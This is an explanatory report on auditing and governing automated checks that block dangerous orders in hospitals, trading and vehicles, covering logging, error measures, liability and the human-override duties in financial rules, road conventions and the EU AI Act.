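The outcome of a block is the hardest information to obtain, because it may become clear only weeks later and in another department. A hospital could record whether the patient received the drug within a day of each block, then examine a random sample of blocks in detail.

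Records of blocked orders do not include the orders that the check should have blocked but allowed. The software should therefore also count the orders it allows, record the rule version it used, and keep full details of a random sample of them. Without that count, nobody can calculate the share of orders blocked or distinguish a week with nothing to block from one in which the check examined no orders.

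Operators should be able to read the records of their own blocks, though their access has to be narrower where the law forbids telling a customer why a bank has stopped a payment. The people who maintain the rules need all the records. The supplier can usually work with records that leave out names. Accident investigators need the original records, in a form that neither the operator nor the rule's author can alter. It is harder to decide what managers should see. If they use override records to discipline staff, operators may type whatever reason attracts least attention, and the records will be useless for correcting the rule. But if managers never see them, nobody may stop a doctor who overrides every block. One solution is to let a reviewer examine the records first and send managers only cases of apparent recklessness.

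### Auditing a check that nobody sees

A check that rarely blocks anything gives its users little chance to notice when it fails. Suppose that a check blocks λ orders a week on average, at random times. The probability that a working check stays silent for t weeks is

P(silence) = e^(−λt).

This falls below 1% when t is greater than about 4.6 ÷ λ. The lead reminder normally appeared about 208 times a day, so a single day without one should have prompted an investigation. A check that blocks one order a week could by chance block nothing for nearly five weeks, and one that blocks an order once a year could block nothing for more than four years. Counting such rare blocks cannot reveal a failure in time, so the organisation has to send test orders through the live system regularly, mark them so that they cannot take effect, and raise an alarm if the check allows one.

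When a check acts often, software can track how often it does so. *Development, Implementation, and Evaluation of a Personalized Machine Learning Algorithm* describes a dashboard for a model that suppressed some reminders about shingles vaccination. Doctors could not see the suppressed reminders, so the dashboard tracked the daily number of reminders and the share suppressed. If the number departed from its usual pattern, staff could examine the detailed logs.

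*Unsupervised anomaly detection of implausible electronic health records* cites a comparison of six statistical methods for detecting sudden changes in such counts. All six found the known faults in four hospital systems. This does not show how many false alarms they would raise in daily use or whether they would find unknown faults.

A gradual fault is harder to detect than a sudden one. The amiodarone reminder appeared about 29% less often than expected over the whole period, but its frequency hardly fell from one week to the next. Comparing the number of reminders with the number of patients taking the drug would have revealed the gap sooner. The patient count would have to come from a source such as the pharmacy's deliveries, because one based on code 40 would have fallen along with the reminders.

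### Measures to follow

Four measures cover most of what an organisation needs to know, but each has a weakness.

| Measure | Calculation | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| False blocks per 10,000 orders | 10,000 × wrong blocks ÷ all orders checked | It falls to zero if the check stops working |
| Missed orders found later, per 10,000 orders | 10,000 × dangerous orders that took effect ÷ all orders checked | It rises when staff search harder |
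| Override rate and appropriateness | Overrides ÷ soft blocks, and correct overrides ÷ all overrides | Both can look good while operators override most of the correct blocks |
| Time to lift a wrong block | From the block until the order takes effect | It leaves out orders that operators abandoned |

To calculate the first and third measures, someone must judge which blocks were wrong. If there are too many blocks to review, a random sample will do. The reviewers should not know whether the operator overrode a block, because that could influence their judgement.

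The average time to lift a wrongful block leaves out the orders that operators abandon. Suppose a check wrongly blocks ten orders, and operators lift six of the blocks within two minutes but give up on the other four. The average looks excellent, although 40% of the wrongly blocked orders never took effect. The organisation should report the number of abandoned orders and the longest delay alongside the average.

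A fall in the number of blocks can be good or bad news. In an invented example, a hospital checks 100,000 orders a month, of which 200 are dangerous. The check catches 90% of the dangerous orders and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the rest, so it blocks about 280 orders a month. Some months later, the number of blocks has halved. Doctors may be placing fewer dangerous orders after training, or a software change may be letting half of all orders bypass the check.

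| | At first | Safer orders | Broken check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous orders | 200 | 44 | 200 |
| Correct blocks | 180 | 40 | 90 |
| False blocks | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| **Total blocks** | **280** | **140** | **140** |
| Share of blocks that are correct | 64% | 29% | 64% |
| Missed orders | 20 | 4 | 110 |

A manager who looked only at the total could not tell the last two columns apart. The share of correct blocks is misleading here, because it falls when orders become safer and stays the same when the check breaks. The number of missed orders differs greatly, but the hospital may not discover them for months. It can find out sooner by sending 20 dangerous test orders through the routes that doctors use. A working check should block about 18 of them, and the broken one only about nine.

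### Who answers for a mistake

The operator, whoever wrote the rule, the organisation that sets the limit and the software supplier can all contribute when a check blocks a good order or misses a bad one. It is fair to hold each responsible for what they could have known and changed at the time.

In the first, a hospital sets a hard limit on morphine. One night a doctor orders more than the limit for a cancer patient whose body is used to opioids. The order is right, but the rule does not account for earlier prescriptions. Only a pharmacist can lift the block, none is on duty, and the patient spends four hours in pain.

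In the second, a supplier's update changes the code for warfarin. A rule that should block a dangerous combination of warfarin and another drug no longer detects warfarin, so a doctor's order for both drugs goes through and the patient bleeds.

| Party | Duty | False block on morphine | Missed warfarin combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Take ordinary care over the order and report a block that seems wrong | Not responsible, if the doctor called for help | Partly responsible, if the other drug was plainly visible in the record |
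| Author of the rule | Choose the right condition and test it | Responsible for leaving out earlier prescriptions | Responsible only if the author knew of the update and did not retest |
| Organisation | Set the limit, provide someone to lift blocks and monitor the check | Responsible for having nobody on duty | Responsible for having no test that would have revealed the silence |
| Supplier | Make the software work as described and announce changes | Not responsible, unless the software could not do what the supplier had promised | Responsible for changing the code without warning |

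The warfarin case is harder because the doctor did make a mistake. But the hospital installed the check because doctors make such mistakes, and it cannot treat the doctor as the only safeguard after telling staff that the software would catch these mistakes. The doctor's share of the responsibility should be even smaller if the screen indicated that the check was working.

*Where Does Responsibility Lie?*, a legal analysis of harm from flawed decision-support software, separates errors in the system itself from errors that a screen's design leads clinicians to make. The second kind can easily look like the clinician's fault, because the clinician pressed the key. The clinician's best defence is then a record of what the screen showed.

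Dividing responsibility four ways may also lead each party to expect another to notice a fault. The organisation can reduce this risk by naming one person as the owner of each rule, with the authority to switch it off and a duty to check that it still works.

The software's permissions have to match the written division of responsibilities, because a limit that operators can raise themselves is in practice a soft block. At Citigroup, changes to a limit on the size of certain automatic price quotes needed a committee's approval. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority, traders made about 985 changes without approval between January 2020 and February 2021, and 31 of these raised the limit. The traders did not know that they needed approval, and the software evidently did not stop them.

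### What financial rules require

The US Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) market-access rule, Rule 15c3-5, covers brokers that trade directly on an exchange or give customers access to one. These brokers must have controls that reject orders outside appropriate limits on price or size. They must review the controls at least once a year under written procedures and document the review, according to the Federal Register's *Risk management controls for brokers or dealers with market access* (2010). Each broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule. The rule's text, as published by Nasdaq, also requires brokers to keep the procedures and reviews in their records.

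The SEC's staff add that the broker must have direct and exclusive control over these checks, with limited exceptions, so a customer in a hurry normally cannot raise the limit on its own orders. The rule still appears to be in force. PolicyRisk's *SEC Keeps Brokers' Risk Paperwork Rolling Indefinitely*, a summary of an SEC notice, gives the agency's estimate that about 500 brokers each spend 160 hours a year on compliance.

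The chief executive's signature makes a named person with authority answerable for the checks, but it does not ensure that anyone finds a fault. Citigroup's London business also reviewed its limits every year, but an outside review in 2022 found that the previous year's review had missed a wrongly documented limit. Some of the checks in the trader's order system were missing from the bank's inventory.

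In the United Kingdom, the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Citigroup partly under two of its rules on algorithmic trading. Rule 2.1 requires effective controls that keep trading within appropriate limits and prevent erroneous orders. Rule 2.2(2) requires firms to test their systems fully and monitor them properly. The authority also expects firms to test controls before use and revalidate them periodically. It applied these rules to events between 2018 and 2022, so a firm designing a check now should look for later amendments.

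### What road-traffic conventions require

The 1968 Convention on Road Traffic requires drivers to control their vehicles, but it does not always require that they be able to override a hard block on steering. An amendment that took effect in 2016 accepts systems that influence driving if they meet international technical regulations for vehicles, or if the driver can override them or switch them off. The technical regulation for a particular steering system may still require an override.

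The 1949 convention, which binds the United States and Japan among others, also requires drivers to be able to control their vehicles at all times. A manufacturer that sells the same car in several countries may therefore choose a soft block because it is easier to defend in all of them.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The main requirements of the EU's AI Act apply to systems it classes as high-risk. Article 12 requires these systems to record events automatically. Articles 19 and 26 require suppliers and the organisations that use the systems to keep the logs they control, normally for at least six months. A fault like the one in the amiodarone rule can last much longer, so logs kept only for the legal minimum would not always show how it began. Article 14 requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them, and Article 26 requires the organisations that use them to assign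 this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them but left the wording of all four articles unchanged. It also redefined a "safety component" as a part intended to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or one whose failure endangers people or property. An AI check that blocks dangerous orders fits this definition well, but whether it counts as high-risk depends on where it is used.

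| AI check | Position under the Act |
|---|---|
| A safety component in managing road traffic or supplying electricity | The duties apply from 2 December 2027 |
| Prescribing software that counts as a medical device and needs outside assessment | The duties apply from 2 August 2028 |
| A safety component in a car, train or aircraft | The four articles do not apply directly, and equivalent duties can come through the sector's own laws |
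| A safety component in factory machinery | The same, with new requirements due to apply by 2 August 2028 |
| A check in a weapon | Outside the Act if the use is exclusively military |

A system on the market before these dates must comply only if its maker later changes the design significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The requirements for medical devices may still change. By August 2027 the European Commission must specify where other product laws protect people as well as the Act does, and it can then limit the Act's requirements, including those on records and oversight.

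### Whether a hard block can comply

Article 14 requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to disregard, override or reverse its output in any particular situation. A check's output is its classification of an order as dangerous and the resulting block. A soft block clearly meets the requirement because the operator can lift it.

A hard block can probably meet it too. The article gives this power to the people the organisation has chosen to oversee the system, and the operator need not be one of them. If a pharmacist can lift a block that a doctor cannot, a person can still override the software. However, the pharmacist has to be competent to judge the order, free to disagree with the machine and available while the patient can still benefit. The morphine block would fail the last condition, at least at night.

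A block that nobody can lift is much harder to defend. The words "in any particular situation" in Article 14 suggest that a person must be able to correct the system in each case where it is wrong, even if its blocks do more good than harm on average. The designer could reply that Article 14 requires these powers only "as appropriate and proportionate", and that oversight is meant to reduce risk, so it is proportionate to leave out an override if the override would let through more dangerous orders than good ones. No regulator or court has yet had to choose between these readings, because the duties have not begun to apply.

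The designer might also argue that people can always switch the whole system off. That option would satisfy the part of the article that lets them decide not to use the system, but using it would remove the protection from every other order, and it would not help someone who has only seconds to act.

Another option is a simpler check. The Act covers systems that infer their outputs, and its introduction excludes software that only follows rules written by people. A fixed maximum dose would therefore normally fall outside the Act, even if nobody could lift the block. A block that nobody can lift is reasonable where the rule is as certain as a railway interlocking's, but a fixed dose limit can be wrong, as it was for the cancer patient. A hospital that chose a fixed limit only to avoid the Act would still need someone who could lift the block.
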